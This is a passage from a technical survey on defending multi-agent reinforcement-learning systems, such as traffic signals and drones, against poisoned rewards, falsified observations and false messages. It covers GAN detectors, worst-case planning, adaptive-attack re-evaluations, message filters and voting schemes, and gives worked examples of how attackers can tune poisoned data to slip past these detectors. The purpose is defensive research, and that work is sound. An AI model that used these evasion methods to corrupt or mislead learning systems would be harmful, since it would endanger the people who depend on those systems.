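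A milder option is to keep suspicious transitions but train on them less often. The algorithm could also set them aside until similar ones arrive from a source the attacker is unlikely to control. Either way, an operator should measure the false-alarm rate separately for accidents, emergencies and other situations where mistakes have serious consequences.

### False rewards in normal transitions

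A program can detect some false rewards by addition, without a GAN. For example, if the reward is minus the total number of waiting vehicles and the four observed counts add up to 10, the reward should be −10. If the recorded reward is −40, either the reward or at least one of the counts is wrong.

Many rewards depend on things the agents do not observe. Suppose the reward also includes waiting pedestrians, whom no camera counts. With the same traffic, it is −10 half the time and −40 half the time, whichever road gets the green light. The attacker changes a fifth of the east–west records from −10 to −40 and a fifth of the north–south records from −40 to −10:

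| Action | Rewards of −40, true | Rewards of −40, poisoned | Average reward, true | Average reward, poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| East–west | 50% | 70% | −25 | −31 |
| North–south | 50% | 30% | −25 | −19 |

The agents learn to prefer north–south, although the two actions are equally good. Each false record is identical to a true record that could have occurred, so a discriminator that scores transitions one at a time cannot tell the two apart, however well it has learned the clean data. If the buffer contains equally many records of both actions, the overall mix of rewards does not change either.

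A test on groups of records could still reveal the attack. Among 100 east–west records, about 50 should have a reward of −40, with a standard deviation of 5, so finding 70 would be very unlikely by chance. The discriminator could therefore score batches of transitions instead of single ones, but the defender would still not know which rewards in a suspicious batch to correct.

### Planning for the worst plausible rewards

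A defence without a GAN avoids the need to identify false records. Banihashem, Singla and Radanovic (2021), in *Defense Against Reward Poisoning Attacks in Reinforcement Learning*, assume that the attacker makes the smallest change to the rewards that puts the target policy ahead of every other by a chosen margin. The agent works backwards from the poisoned rewards $\hat{R}$ to all the true rewards $R$ that such an attack could have turned into them. It then chooses the policy with the best score $\rho$ in the worst of these cases:

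$$\max_{\pi} \; \min_{R} \; \rho^{\pi}(R) \quad \text{for all } R \text{ that the attack would turn into } \hat{R}$$

Take a single decision in which east–west really earns −10 and north–south −16. An attacker who wants north–south to lead by 1 has to close a gap of 6 and add 1. With the size of the change measured as ordinary (Euclidean) distance, the cheapest way is to move both rewards by 3.5, to −13.5 and −12.5. The agent receives these figures and reasons that the true rewards were $-13.5 + \alpha$ and $-12.5 - \alpha$ for some unknown $\alpha \ge 0$. If it chooses east–west with probability $p$, its expected reward is

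$$-12.5 - p + \alpha(2p - 1)$$

If $p$ is below one half, a large enough $\alpha$ makes the result arbitrarily bad. If $p$ is one half, the result is −13 for any $\alpha$, and raising $p$ further lowers the worst case. The agent therefore chooses each action half the time and receives −13. It would receive −16 without the defence and −10 if it knew the true rewards. Banihashem and colleagues proved that the true score of the defended policy is never lower than its score under the poisoned rewards, provided the agent does not underestimate the attacker's margin.

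That proviso is a serious weakness. If the agent assumes a margin of at most 0.5, it takes the observed lead of 1 as genuine, chooses north–south and gets no protection. Overestimating the margin can also reduce its reward. If nobody attacked and the rewards really are −13.5 and −12.5, the cautious agent needlessly loses half a point.

In a simulated chain of four states, the attacker's policy scored −0.42, the defended policy 0.03 and the best policy 0.34. The defence also improved the agent's score in two larger environments, with 9 and 18 states, as long as it did not underestimate the margin. Adding random noise to the rewards after the attack made the defence less effective. The agent looks for alternatives that trail the target policy by exactly the same margin, because these are the ones whose scores the attacker had to lower, and noise makes the margins harder to match.

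All these tests had one agent, a small table of states and an attacker who did not respond to the defence. Extending the method to a team would mean working backwards through a different attack. Wu and colleagues measure the size of their attack as the sum of absolute changes, so every way of dividing the 7 points between the two actions gives the same total. North–south could then be far worse than −16 while the east–west reward is untouched, and the worst-case rule would avoid north–south altogether.

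Compared with a GAN filter, this defence needs no trusted records and can limit the damage from false rewards that look normal, but it depends on a correct model of the attacker. Using both may not help, because a filter that removes some of the false records changes the average rewards by different amounts in different states, which would blur the margins much as the noise did.

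## What the defences need for training, and how they compare

A GAN filter needs trusted records because it also learns any false ones as normal. If their share is $\varepsilon$, a perfectly trained GAN learns the mixture

$$p_{data}(x) = (1-\varepsilon)\,p_{normal}(x) + \varepsilon\,p_{attack}(x)$$

### How much poison is too much

Suppose that in clean records of the evening rush, a camera reports 12 waiting vehicles 8 per cent of the time and 2 vehicles 0.1 per cent of the time. An ideal detector flags any count that makes up less than 1 per cent of its training data. An attacker plants false records that all report 2 vehicles.

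| False records in the training data | Share reporting 12 | Share reporting 2 | Alarm for a count of 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8.0% | 0.1% | Yes |
| 1% | 7.9% | 1.1% | No |
| 5% | 7.6% | 5.1% | No |

One false record in a hundred is enough to stop the detector from flagging this count. If the attacker instead spread the 5 per cent evenly over 20 equally rare counts, each would reach only about 0.35 per cent and would still raise an alarm. A few false records that repeat one count can therefore do more damage than a larger number spread over many counts.

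In *Unsupervised Learning of Anomaly Detection from Contaminated Image Data*, Berg, Ahlberg and Felsberg (2019) found that leading GAN detectors became less accurate when their training images included anomalies. Training an extra encoder together with the generator reduced this drop in accuracy. *Fixing Bias in Reconstruction-based Anomaly Detection with Lipschitz Discriminators* (2019) tested detectors that treat one handwritten digit as normal, with up to 10 per cent of other digits mixed into the training set. Most worked well on clean data but got worse rapidly as the share of other digits rose.

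Some detectors tolerate contamination better. *Towards a General Time Series Anomaly Detector with Adaptive Bottlenecks* (2024) reports that its model, which also uses adversarial training, remained generally robust with 10 per cent contamination. But none of these tests used anomalies chosen for their effect on the detector. The digit test drew its contamination at random from nine other digits, so it resembles the varied poison more than the repetitive kind.

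*Leveraging Contaminated Datasets to Learn Clean-Data Distribution with Purified Generative Adversarial Networks* (2023) presents a method for handling contaminated training data when the defender has a few known anomalies. The GAN trains on both and learns to exclude whatever resembles the anomalies. The method therefore lacks a GAN's usual advantage of needing no attack examples.

### Where clean data could come from

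A simulator can produce any amount of attack-free data, but simulated traffic differs from real traffic. In Jinan, a recovery model fitted to a different city made journeys slower than using no recovery model. The alternative is to record the real system while people check its readings independently, for example by counting vehicles by hand.

Kazari and colleagues' detectors for continuous actions give a rough idea of how long it might take to collect enough clean records. They are not GANs, but they also learn normal behaviour from such records. Training took 5,000 or 20,000 episodes, depending on the game, which is between 500,000 and a million steps if every episode ran to its time limit. A traffic signal that acts every five seconds would need 29 to 58 days to record that many steps. Records from June alone would also include no traffic in snow, so the first winter storm could look like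 an attack.

### When the generator leaves something out

Clean data do not help if the GAN learns only part of them. In mode collapse, the generator loses some of the clusters, or modes, in normal data, as happened in Haloui and colleagues' seven-cluster test. In *The GAN is dead; long live the GAN!*, Huang and colleagues trace this to the original GAN loss, under which the discriminator only has to separate real samples from generated ones. If a single boundary separates them, the generator can succeed by moving all its samples just across it, even if they all land in the same cluster.

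At a traffic signal beside a stadium, for example, 10 to 14 vehicles wait on the northern road on ordinary evenings, and 58 to 62 wait after a match. Match evenings make up 2 per cent of the clean records. The defence replaces each count with the nearest one that the generator can produce, and raises an alarm if the two differ by more than 5. A complete generator produces both ranges, while a collapsed one produces only counts from 10 to 14.

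| True count | Reported count | Complete generator | Collapsed generator |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 60 | No alarm, 60 | False alarm, 14 |
| 60 | 45 (attack) | Alarm, 58 | Alarm, 14 |
| 60 | 12 (attack) | No alarm, 12 | No alarm, 12 |
| 12 | 60 (attack) | No alarm, 60 | Alarm, 14 |

With the collapsed generator, every match evening causes a false alarm and a repair that hides 46 vehicles. This problem is easy to miss because the overall false-alarm rate is only 2 per cent. The collapsed generator catches the attack in the last row only because it rejects every count of 60, true or false.

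Mode collapse is easy to test for when the operator knows the modes, but much harder to notice when the generator has lost a situation nobody thought to check. Of 10,000 generated counts, for example, about 200 should fall in the match range, and none will if the generator has lost that mode.

Widely separated modes are especially hard for a GAN to learn. *Parallelly Tempered Generative Adversarial Nets* (2024) shows that when the generator covers only part of the data, the critic's training signal becomes noisier the further away the missing part is. Queues near 12 and near 60 with nothing in between are therefore harder to learn than queues spread evenly over the same range. The paper's method also trains on smoothed versions of the data, in which the modes are less distinct.

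### What a gradient penalty fixes

The Wasserstein GAN measures how far probability has to move to turn the generated distribution into the real one. If the real count is always 12 and the generator always outputs 20, the distance is 8, and it shrinks to 4 when the generator outputs 16 instead. The Jensen–Shannon divergence behind the original GAN is the same in both cases, so it can't guide the generator towards the real count.

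Measuring the Wasserstein distance requires the critic's slope to stay at or below 1, which the first Wasserstein GANs enforced by restricting the size of the critic's weights. Gulrajani, Ahmed and colleagues (2017), in *Improved Training of Wasserstein GANs*, showed that this can produce critics that are too simple, and replaced it with a penalty on the slope:

$$L_{critic} = \mathbb{E}_{z}[D(G(z))] - \mathbb{E}_{x}[D(x)] + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{\hat{x}}\Big[\big(\|\nabla_{\hat{x}} D(\hat{x})\|_2 - 1\big)^2\Big]$$

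The generator minimises $-\mathbb{E}_{z}[D(G(z))]$. Each $\hat{x}$ is a random point on the straight line between a real sample and a generated one. For a real count of 12 and a generated count of 20, $\hat{x}$ might be 18. If the critic's slope there is 1.5, the penalty with the usual $\lambda = 10$ is 10 × (1.5 − 1)², or 2.5. The critic takes five training steps for each generator step.

The penalty makes training depend much less on the design of the networks. Gulrajani and colleagues trained 200 randomly chosen designs on small photographs. By a moderate standard of image quality, 189 succeeded with the penalty and 42 with the original GAN loss. This helps defenders because they often have to design a network for data that few others have modelled. The researchers did not claim, however, that their 200 designs were representative. In another test, training with the penalty took longer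 than training a standard convolutional GAN, but image quality was more stable at the end.

### What it leaves unsolved

Training may still fail to settle. *Which Training Methods for GANs do actually Converge?* (2018) proved that Wasserstein GANs do not always converge, with or without this penalty, even when they start near the solution. As Huang and colleagues explain, the penalty still favours a slope of 1 when the generator is already correct, and that slope pushes the generator away again. Later penalties favour a slope of zero instead:

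$$R_1 = \frac{\gamma}{2}\,\mathbb{E}_{x \sim p_{data}}\big[\|\nabla_x D(x)\|^2\big], \qquad R_2 = \frac{\gamma}{2}\,\mathbb{E}_{x \sim p_g}\big[\|\nabla_x D(x)\|^2\big]$$

Here $\gamma$ sets the strength of the penalty. Huang and colleagues tested the penalties on images that each combine three handwritten digits, which gives 1,000 equally common combinations. Training broke down with $R_1$ alone and was stable with both penalties, but a GAN with the original loss still produced only 693 of the combinations. Switching to their paired loss produced all 1,000. A GAN can therefore train stably and still miss modes, even when none of them is rare.

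Because they flatten the discriminator's score, these penalties suit defences that use the generator better than those that rely on that score.

*Improving the Improved Training of Wasserstein GANs* (2018) points out that the Wasserstein penalty controls the critic only at the sampled points and leaves large parts of the data space unchecked. Those parts may include the attacker's data.

### When the agents keep learning

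A model of normal behaviour becomes outdated when the agents change their policies. For example, the discrete-action detector by Kazari and colleagues gives a traffic signal an average score of −0.28 if it chooses east–west 80 per cent of the time, as the detector predicts. If further training makes the signal choose east–west only 50 per cent of the time, the average falls to −0.69, and an alarm threshold of −0.6 would produce false alarms. A GAN that scores queues has the same problem.

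Researchers do not appear to have measured how well each of the three main remedies protects a GAN defence, so their drawbacks have to be inferred from how they work.

Retraining the GAN on recent data is the simplest option, but each round needs new clean records. If the GAN needs 29 days of records and the agents update their policies every week, its training set always mixes records from about four policies, with the fewest from the current one. People have also had the least time to check the most recent records for attacks.

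*Off-Policy Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Arnob, 2020) retrains a discriminator after every episode, but for imitation rather than defence. The discriminator compares an agent's behaviour with a fixed set of expert demonstrations. A defender has no such reference, because it has no recording of how a future policy should behave.

Arnob's discriminator also illustrates conditioning on the policy. Its output is

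$$D(s,a,s') = \frac{e^{f(s,a,s')}}{e^{f(s,a,s')} + \pi(a \mid s)}$$

where $f$ is a learned score and $\pi(a \mid s)$ the probability that the agent's current policy gives to the action. With $e^f = 0.5$, the output is 0.5 if that probability is 0.5, and 0.8 if it falls to 0.125. The judgement therefore changes with the policy even before the network is retrained.

A GAN defence could use the current policy's probabilities in the same way, so that an action the agents have recently learned to prefer no longer looks suspicious. It would need an up-to-date copy of every policy, and training data from many policies to handle new ones. It could also miss an attack on observations. If an attacker lowers a count from 12 to 2, the policy responds to the 2 as it should, and its action looks normal. To detect this, the defence would have to calculate the expected action from other data, such as the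 neighbours' observations.

Freezing the agents avoids both problems. In both their studies, Kazari and colleagues trained the team first, fixed its policies and only then trained the detectors. The drawback is that frozen agents cannot adapt to roadworks or a new housing estate. Alternating a week of learning with 29 days of recording under fixed policies would allow about ten rounds of learning a year. The old detector would be unreliable during each learning week, when poisoned data could do lasting harm. For traffic signals, whose surroundings usually change slowly, this still looks like the safest choice, provided people check the data more closely while the agents learn.

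### One model for each agent or one for the team

As with the two bus cameras, separate models miss contradictions between agents, and the difference can be large. Suppose departures from the northwest intersection towards the northeast one and arrivals there have a correlation of 0.9. In one period, departures are one standard deviation above average and arrivals one below. Two separate models see nothing unusual, and their squared deviations add up to 2. A joint model uses the correlation and gets

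$$\frac{1^2 + 2 \times 0.9 + 1^2}{1 - 0.9^2} = 20$$

If both numbers were one standard deviation above average, the joint result would be only about 1.

Kazari and colleagues measured a similar effect within the actions of a single agent. Their continuous-action detector normally models how the parts of an action vary together. When it modelled the parts as independent, its AUC against random actions fell from 0.99 to 0.73 in the carrying game and from 0.84 to 0.53 in a chase game.

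A joint model has more to learn, however. If each of ten intersections can be either quiet or busy, there are 1,024 combinations, about as many as in the digit test, where a GAN trained with the original loss missed 307 of 1,000. Neighbouring intersections tend to be busy at the same time, so many combinations will be rare or absent, but a GAN is most likely to miss the rare ones.

In a team of ten where every agent watches all the others, Kazari and colleagues' method needs 90 networks. All the agents that watch the same teammate can share one network, but only if the agents' observations have the same size and a similar structure. Sharing reduces the number of networks to ten, and each network learns from more data. Accuracy hardly changed in the researchers' tests.

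The amount of data agents must send to a joint model depends on what they observe. Ten traffic signals with 12 lane counts each would send 120 numbers per step to a central point. In one of Kazari and colleagues' games, ten agents each observe a colour image of 84 by 84 pixels, so together they would send about 212,000 numbers per step.

A joint model may also detect an attack without identifying the victim. Kazari and colleagues note this limitation for centralised versions of single-agent detectors. Hiding each agent's data in turn, as with the solar readings, could identify the victim but would require one extra check per agent.

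A compromise is to use one model for each pair of neighbours. One hundred intersections in a square grid have 180 such pairs, and similar pairs could share a model. Each model needs data from only two intersections and can detect contradictions in their data, unless the attacker controls both.

### What 185 studies report

Many of these difficulties also appear in computer security more widely. *Adversarial Defense in Cybersecurity* (Ndayipfukamiye, Ding and colleagues, 2025) reviews 185 studies of GAN defences published between January 2021 and August 2025, mainly on network intrusion, malware, phishing, fraud and connected devices. Many of the GANs generate artificial attack data to train a separate classifier, which is a different task from checking or repairing an agent's observations.

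The review's findings on stability are mixed. Wasserstein GANs with a gradient penalty are the most common choice in the most successful studies, and the reviewers credit them with stable training and varied output. But they also describe mode collapse and instability as particular problems in Wasserstein and hybrid GANs. Results depend heavily on settings such as the learning rate and batch size, whereas Gulrajani and colleagues needed almost no tuning for images. The penalty may therefore work less reliably on defenders' own data.

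Ndayipfukamiye and colleagues found that GANs need substantial computing power, which limits their use on small devices. For a team of agents, training can take place on a central computer, so the computation needed to run the finished model matters more. This ranges from a single evaluation for a discriminator to 2,000 per observation for Defense-GAN's search.

The reviewers found no agreed benchmark datasets or measures of robustness. Many studies rely on old data, few share their code, and large tests in real systems are lacking. Reported gains of 12 per cent on one dataset and 22 per cent on another are therefore little help in judging which defence is better.

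The review may count some results twice because, by its own classification, 31 of its 185 studies are surveys and the other 154 contain original experiments. It also includes 38 conference papers, although its selection rules allow only journal articles.

### The cases side by side

The GAN defences for agents and related systems are just as hard to compare, because they do different jobs and use different data. In the table, no system with several learning agents faces an attacker.

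| Case | The GAN's job | Do agents learn? | Attacker? | Training data | Test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense-GAN | Finds the nearest normal image | No agents | Yes | Clean images | Image datasets |
| APE-GAN | Repairs an image in one pass | No agents | Yes | Clean images and manipulated copies | Image datasets |
| RL-VAEGAN | Restores the style of clean observations | One agent | Yes | Clean and manipulated observations | Simulation |
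| *GAN and Multi-Agent DRL Based Decentralized Traffic Light Signal Control* | Estimates traffic across the network | Several | No | Traffic data from the whole network | Simulation |
| Traffic control by Xu and colleagues | Estimates missing traffic data | Several | No | Traffic data | Simulation |
| Voltage control by Hossain and colleagues | Estimates unmeasured solar output | Several | No | Records of solar output | Simulated 34-bus feeder |
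| Drone formation by Wen and Feroskhan | Corrects each drone's response to commands | No, fixed formation controller | Yes | Responses to random commands | Flights with three drones |
| VehiGAN | Flags false messages | No | Yes | Honest messages, plus attacks for choosing models | Traffic simulation |
| Experience generation by Huang, Ley and colleagues | Generates extra transitions | One agent | No | Transitions from 500 random games | Simulated pole balancing |
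| De-Pois | Filters poisoned training examples | No agents | Yes | A small trusted set | Image and house-price datasets |
| Federated filter by Zafar and colleagues | Generates images for testing clients' updates | No, clients train a classifier | Yes | A sound shared model, no real images | Simulation with 100 clients |

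## What happens when the attacker adapts to the defence

In many of these tests, the attack did not adapt to the defence. Suppose an attacker has 20 ways to falsify vehicle counts, and a GAN detector catches 19 of them. If researchers test the detector with all 20, it scores 95 per cent. But an attacker who knows how the detector works, or can try it out beforehand, will use the one method it misses, and the detector will catch nothing.

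Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, call an attack adaptive if the attacker designs it after the defence is complete, using knowledge of how the defence works. The attacker must respect only the limits that the researchers state in advance, such as the largest permitted change to an image. No number of failed attacks can prove that a defence is secure, because a single successful one would show that it fails.

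### The re-evaluation of Defense-GAN

Defense-GAN, which replaces an image with the closest one its generator can produce, looked secure at first. In tests on handwritten digits, Samangouei and colleagues gave the attacker full knowledge of the classifier and the defence, including the random starting points of the search for the closest image. Under the most powerful of their three attacks, the four classifiers still labelled 91.6 to 98.9 per cent of the digits correctly.

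They attributed this to the length of the search, since an attacker has to calculate each pixel's effect through every step. Under a simpler attack, accuracy rose from 94.7 per cent with 25 steps to 98.8 per cent with 200, which they took as evidence that a longer search makes the defence more robust.

Athalye and colleagues drew the opposite conclusion. The most powerful attack could change an image without limit, even turning a 3 into an 8, so it should have succeeded every time. Its frequent failures therefore pointed to a fault in the attack. The long search had made the attacker's calculation useless without making the classifier safe. The paper calls this effect obfuscated gradients. A gradient describes how small changes to the image would affect the classifier's output.

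A test that tries only small changes to the data can miss an attack if the system rounds its inputs. For example, if a traffic signal rounds vehicle counts to the nearest ten, changing a true count of 12 to 11 or 13 has no effect because all three round to 10. But a false count of 4 would round to 0, and the signal would treat the road as empty.

Athalye and colleagues then tested attacks designed for Defense-GAN. They found that the generator can produce images that closely resemble a given digit but that the classifier labels wrongly. A perfect search of the generator's outputs would return such an image unchanged, so an ideal version of Defense-GAN would have zero accuracy under this attack. The changes needed were only about one and a half times as large as for an undefended classifier. The real search is less accurate and shifts these images slightly, which happened to protect the classifier.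 A different attack, aimed at the real search, reduced accuracy to 55 per cent.

| Test on handwritten digits | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|
| Original evaluation | 91.6–98.9% |
| Re-evaluation of the real system | 55% |
| Re-evaluation of an ideal system with a perfect search | 0% |

The re-evaluation used a newly trained GAN and a different classifier, but these differences are unlikely to explain a gap of more than 35 percentage points. A better GAN would not solve the problem, because the mistakes come from the classifier behind it. An agent could fail in the same way if its policy handles some normal observations badly.

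Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences from a leading machine-learning conference, including Defense-GAN. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients, and the researchers' new attacks broke six of these completely and Defense-GAN partially. One of the six was PixelDefend, which purifies images with another type of generative model. Its accuracy on small colour photographs under attack fell from a reported 46 per cent to 9 per cent in the re-evaluation. The two defences whose claims held up both used adversarial training, but their accuracy under attack was only 47 and 15 per cent.

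### Stricter standards for testing

Athalye and colleagues list several signs that a test has underestimated the attacker. One is that attackers with less knowledge do more damage than those with more, as happened in the original Defense-GAN tests. Other signs are that a one-step attack does better than one that refines its changes over many steps, that random guessing finds failures a systematic attack missed, or that larger changes do not help the attacker.

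They also recommend counting the most harmful attack for each input instead of averaging each attack separately:

$$\text{accuracy under attack} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\,\min_{a}\, c(x_i, a)$$

Here $c(x_i,a)$ is 1 if the answer for input $x_i$ is still right under attack $a$, and 0 otherwise. Suppose two attacks each make a traffic signal give the wrong answer in four of ten traffic situations, but never in the same ones. Measured separately, each attack leaves the signal right in 60 per cent of situations. An attacker who picks the more effective attack for each situation leaves it right in only 20 per cent.

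Athalye and colleagues argue that a defence is not more robust just because attacks on it take longer to compute. They consider two defences equally robust if both fail equally often, even if an attack takes one second to prepare against the first and ten seconds against the second. They also argue that researchers should assume the attacker knows at least the network's design and how it was trained, and can submit inputs to it.

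By 2020, many developers were testing their defences against adaptive attacks, but often not well enough. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) circumvented 13 published defences whose developers had tried to test them this way. No single strategy would have worked against all 13, and they concluded that such tests could not be automated because each attack needs careful tuning to its target. A standard set of attacks can therefore expose a weak defence, but withstanding those attacks does not prove that a defence is strong.

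Tsingenopoulos, Rimmer and colleagues (2023) point out in *The Adaptive Arms Race* that most adaptive attacks are designed to beat a particular defence but then stay fixed, while a real attacker can keep adjusting to the system's responses. They used reinforcement learning to train both attacks on image classifiers and defences against them. The trained attacks evaded a leading defence that looks for series of similar inputs, so Tsingenopoulos and colleagues argue that defences need to adapt too. The training only tunes methods that people have already thought of, so it does not replace the search for new ones that Tramèr and colleagues call for.

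*Diffusion Guided Adversarial State Perturbations in Reinforcement Learning* reports that realistic false observations cut the rewards of agents that act on images by more than half in various environments, even with the most sophisticated defences.

### A message filter for a team of agents

The closest multi-agent experiment to a test of this kind is in *Mis-spoke or mis-lead* (Xue, Qiu and colleagues, 2022), whose defence, ℜ-MACRL, does not use a GAN. The experiment uses teams whose members send each other messages. In most of the tests, one malicious agent acts normally but alters the messages it sends, and the other agents do not know which teammate to distrust. The attacker learns by reinforcement learning, with the team's loss as its reward and a penalty for straying too far from the original message.

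The defence is a filter with two neural networks. A detector outputs the probability that each message needs repair, and the system randomly selects messages for repair according to those probabilities. A reconstructor replaces the selected messages, and the rest pass through unchanged.

Both networks need examples of altered messages for training. The detector learns from the team's reward and from labels that show which messages are false. The reconstructor learns to reduce the squared difference between its output and the original message. It also trains on unaltered messages, which it should leave unchanged, so a false alarm does less harm. The filter is not a GAN because the two networks work together and neither is trained to fool the other.

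Teams recovered poorly in tests with one part of the filter disabled. Replacing the reconstructor's output with random messages prevented recovery, and so did repairing a randomly chosen agent's messages instead of the ones the detector selected.

With the whole filter in place, teams recovered much of their performance. In a simulated traffic game with one junction, the attack reduced the success rate from 99.9 to 87.2 per cent, and the filter raised it to 96.4 per cent. In a harder version with four junctions, the attack reduced the rate from 94.9 to 88.8 per cent, and the filter raised it to 93.2 per cent. Results in the harder version varied so much between training runs that this improvement may be due to chance.

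### What happened when the attacker learned again

Xue and colleagues then stopped training the filter and let the attacker learn to get past it, using a game where three predators have to cooperate to catch six prey. The table shows how the team's reward changed in two versions of the game.

| Stage | No penalty for failed catches | Penalty for failed catches |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker learns against a team with no filter | Falls by 40% | Falls by 33% |
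| Filter learns against this attacker | Returns almost to normal | Returns almost to normal |
| Attacker learns against the finished filter | Falls by about 30% | Falls by about 20% |

If the reward had fully recovered before the last stage, the filter ultimately prevented only about a quarter of the original damage in one version and two fifths in the other. These shares are rough, partly because the first attacker's training stopped once the reward had fallen to a preset level, and further training might have let it do more damage.

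An attacker can do more damage by learning to send smaller errors that the detector usually misses. Suppose, as a simplified example, that a false message lowers a vehicle count by 8, the detector selects it for repair 90 per cent of the time, and a repair leaves an error of 1. The average error is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 8, or 1.7. If the attacker instead lowers the count by 5 and the detector selects that message only 20 per cent of the time, the average error is 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 5, or 4.2, which is more than twice as large.

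### Training against a growing set of attackers

To prepare the filter for such attackers, Xue and colleagues treat attack and defence as a zero-sum game, in which whatever the team loses, the attacker gains. The defender looks for the filter $\zeta$ that earns the highest total reward against the most harmful attacker $\xi$:

$$\max_{\zeta}\,\min_{\xi}\;\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t}\gamma^t r_t \;\Big|\; \xi, \zeta\Big]$$

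They approximate the solution with a method called Policy-Space Response Oracles, which keeps a collection of filters and a collection of attackers. It works as follows:

1. Every filter plays against every attacker, and the program records the team's average reward for each pairing in a table.
2. The program calculates the best mix of filters and the best mix of attackers for this table.
3. A new attacker learns to do as much damage as possible against the mix of filters, and a new filter learns to protect the team against the mix of attackers.
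4. The program adds both to the collections, plays the missing pairings and returns to step 2. It stops when the new policies are already in the collections or after a set number of rounds.

Suppose the collections contain two filters and two attackers, with these average rewards for the team:

| | Attacker 1 | Attacker 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Filter 1 | 36 | 24 |
| Filter 2 | 28 | 32 |

The team might earn as little as 24 using only filter 1, and as little as 28 using only filter 2. If it uses filter 1 a quarter of the time and filter 2 otherwise, it earns 30 on average against either attacker. A third attacker then trains against this mix, and against it the team earns 30 with filter 1 and 26 with filter 2. The average falls to 27, so the new attacker is added to the table and the search continues.

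Mixing filters protects the team only if the attacker cannot tell which one is in use at any moment. The computation also grows large as rounds are added. Starting from one policy on each side, ten rounds produce 11 filters and 11 attackers, which requires 20 training runs and playing 121 pairings. Reinforcement learning may miss the most harmful attack, so finishing the search does not prove that no harmful attacks remain.

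With one malicious agent, this training gave the team higher rewards than training a single filter in all six settings. In the predator game, the average reward rose from 40.7 to 41.8 without a penalty and from 31.9 to 35.4 with a penalty. In two StarCraft battles, it rose by 8 and 9 per cent. With two malicious agents in larger StarCraft teams, the gains were 2 and 8 per cent. These gains are modest, and the comparison does not show how far rewards would fall if a new attacker trained against the finished mix of filters.

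### How this game differs from training a GAN

The two networks in a GAN compete, as an attacker and a defence do, but the generator is trained only to imitate real data. An attacker tries to lower the team's reward and needs the false data to look real only as far as that helps the attack.

Competing with a generator does not prepare a discriminator for an attacker. For example, if a camera reports two waiting vehicles in 0.1 per cent of clean records, a perfect generator will also produce this count 0.1 per cent of the time, but an attacker would report two vehicles whenever a long queue is waiting.

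Researchers can instead train the generator to act as an attacker. *Generative Models for Security* describes a method in which the generator creates manipulated inputs and a classifier replaces the discriminator, which makes the classifier more robust. An ordinary GAN trains against only the latest version of its opponent, while Policy-Space Response Oracles keep earlier versions too. Keeping earlier opponents could have helped the smart-inverter defender, which learned little about attacks that its only adversary rarely used.

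### Voting on messages

A team can also limit the damage from false messages without identifying them. *Certifiably Robust Policy Learning against Adversarial Communication in Multi-agent Systems* (Sun, Zheng and colleagues, 2022) presents a defence called the ablated message ensemble. During training, with no attacker present, each agent learns to act on its own observations and a small number $k$ of randomly chosen messages. In operation, it works out which action it would choose for every possible group of $k$ messages. If the actions come from a fixed list, it takes the most common choice. If they are numbers, such as speeds, it takes the median.

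In a team of $N$ agents, each agent receives $N-1$ messages. The method requires that the attacker controls fewer than half of them, or

$$C < \frac{N-1}{2}$$

where $C$ is the number of false messages. With seven agents, each receives six messages, so $C$ must be below 3 and the team can tolerate two false messages per agent. The attacker may change these two in any way at all.

For numerical actions, more than half of the groups must also be free of false messages:

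$$\binom{N-1-C}{k} > \frac{1}{2}\binom{N-1}{k}$$

The table applies this condition to seven agents.

| False messages | Messages per group | All groups | Groups without a false message | Guarantee holds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 6 | 5 | Yes |
| 1 | 2 | 15 | 10 | Yes |
| 1 | 3 | 20 | 10 | No |
| 2 | 1 | 6 | 4 | Yes |
| 2 | 2 | 15 | 6 | No |
| 3 | 1 | 6 | 3 | No |

To withstand two false messages, each agent must consider messages one at a time. Suppose four true messages lead a drone to choose speeds of 4.0, 4.2, 4.4 and 4.6 metres per second, and two false ones each lead it to choose 20. The average of all six speeds is about 9.5, but the median is 4.5, within the range of the speeds based on true messages. If a third false message replaced the one that led to 4.6, the median would jump to 12.2.

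This guarantee does not depend on how the attacker chooses the false messages, so it also covers adaptive attackers. However, it only keeps each part of the action within the range that the true messages suggest, which is not always safe. For example, if two true messages suggest passing an obstacle on the left and two suggest passing it on the right, two false messages that suggest flying straight ahead make the median straight ahead, and the drone hits the obstacle.

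When an agent chooses from a fixed list of actions by vote, two false messages that agree will beat four true ones that each suggest a different action. Sun and colleagues therefore guarantee the result only if the winning action has more votes than there are groups containing a false message. With two false messages and one message per group, the winning action needs at least three votes. An agent can check this at every step, but it has to assume a value for $C$, the number of false messages.

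### What the vote costs

Sun and colleagues tested the method with nine agents that collect food and ten that manage stocks of goods. Some attackers used reinforcement learning to minimise their victim's reward. With groups of two messages, the guarantee covers up to two false messages in both tests, and rewards under such attacks stayed close to normal. With three false messages, the defended agents still did better than agents with no defence or with adversarial training. Under strong attacks, those agents sometimes did worse than agents that did not communicate, so researchers should include a team that does not communicate in any test of a message defence.

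Training takes no more computation than usual, but each decision does. With groups of two, each agent in a team of ten must evaluate its policy 36 times per step, and in a team of 100 this would rise to 4,851 times. An agent can evaluate a random selection of groups instead, but then the guarantee holds only with high probability.

Smaller groups make the method more robust but give the agent less information to combine, which reduced rewards when there was no attack. The vote also relies on messages containing overlapping information. If only one of six teammates has seen an accident, the other five may outvote it, just as they would outvote a false report. A traffic signal with only two neighbours gets no protection, because $C$ would have to be below 1. The vote doesn't protect an agent whose own observations are false, either.

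### Preparing for attackers with different aims

BATPAL, short for Bayesian Type-Partitioned Adversarial Learning, protects a team when an attacker controls one member's actions or feeds it false observations. Kazari and Dán (2026) present it in *Bayesian Robust Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Against Unknown Adversaries*, which followed their work on the KTH detectors. The other agents learn to adjust their behaviour to a compromised teammate, rather than filtering data.

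Many earlier methods train a team only against an attacker who tries to minimise its reward. An attacker with another aim, or a teammate with a fault, may behave quite differently, and the team may respond badly. Kazari and Dán therefore sort attacks by how much they harm an ordinary team:

$$\text{severity} = \frac{V_{max} - V}{V_{max} - V_{min}}$$

Here $V_{max}$ is the team's expected reward without an attack, $V_{min}$ its reward under the worst attack on a given agent, and $V$ its reward under the attack being measured. If these are 100, 20 and 80, the severity is 0.25. If severity is divided into four equal levels, this attack belongs to level 1.

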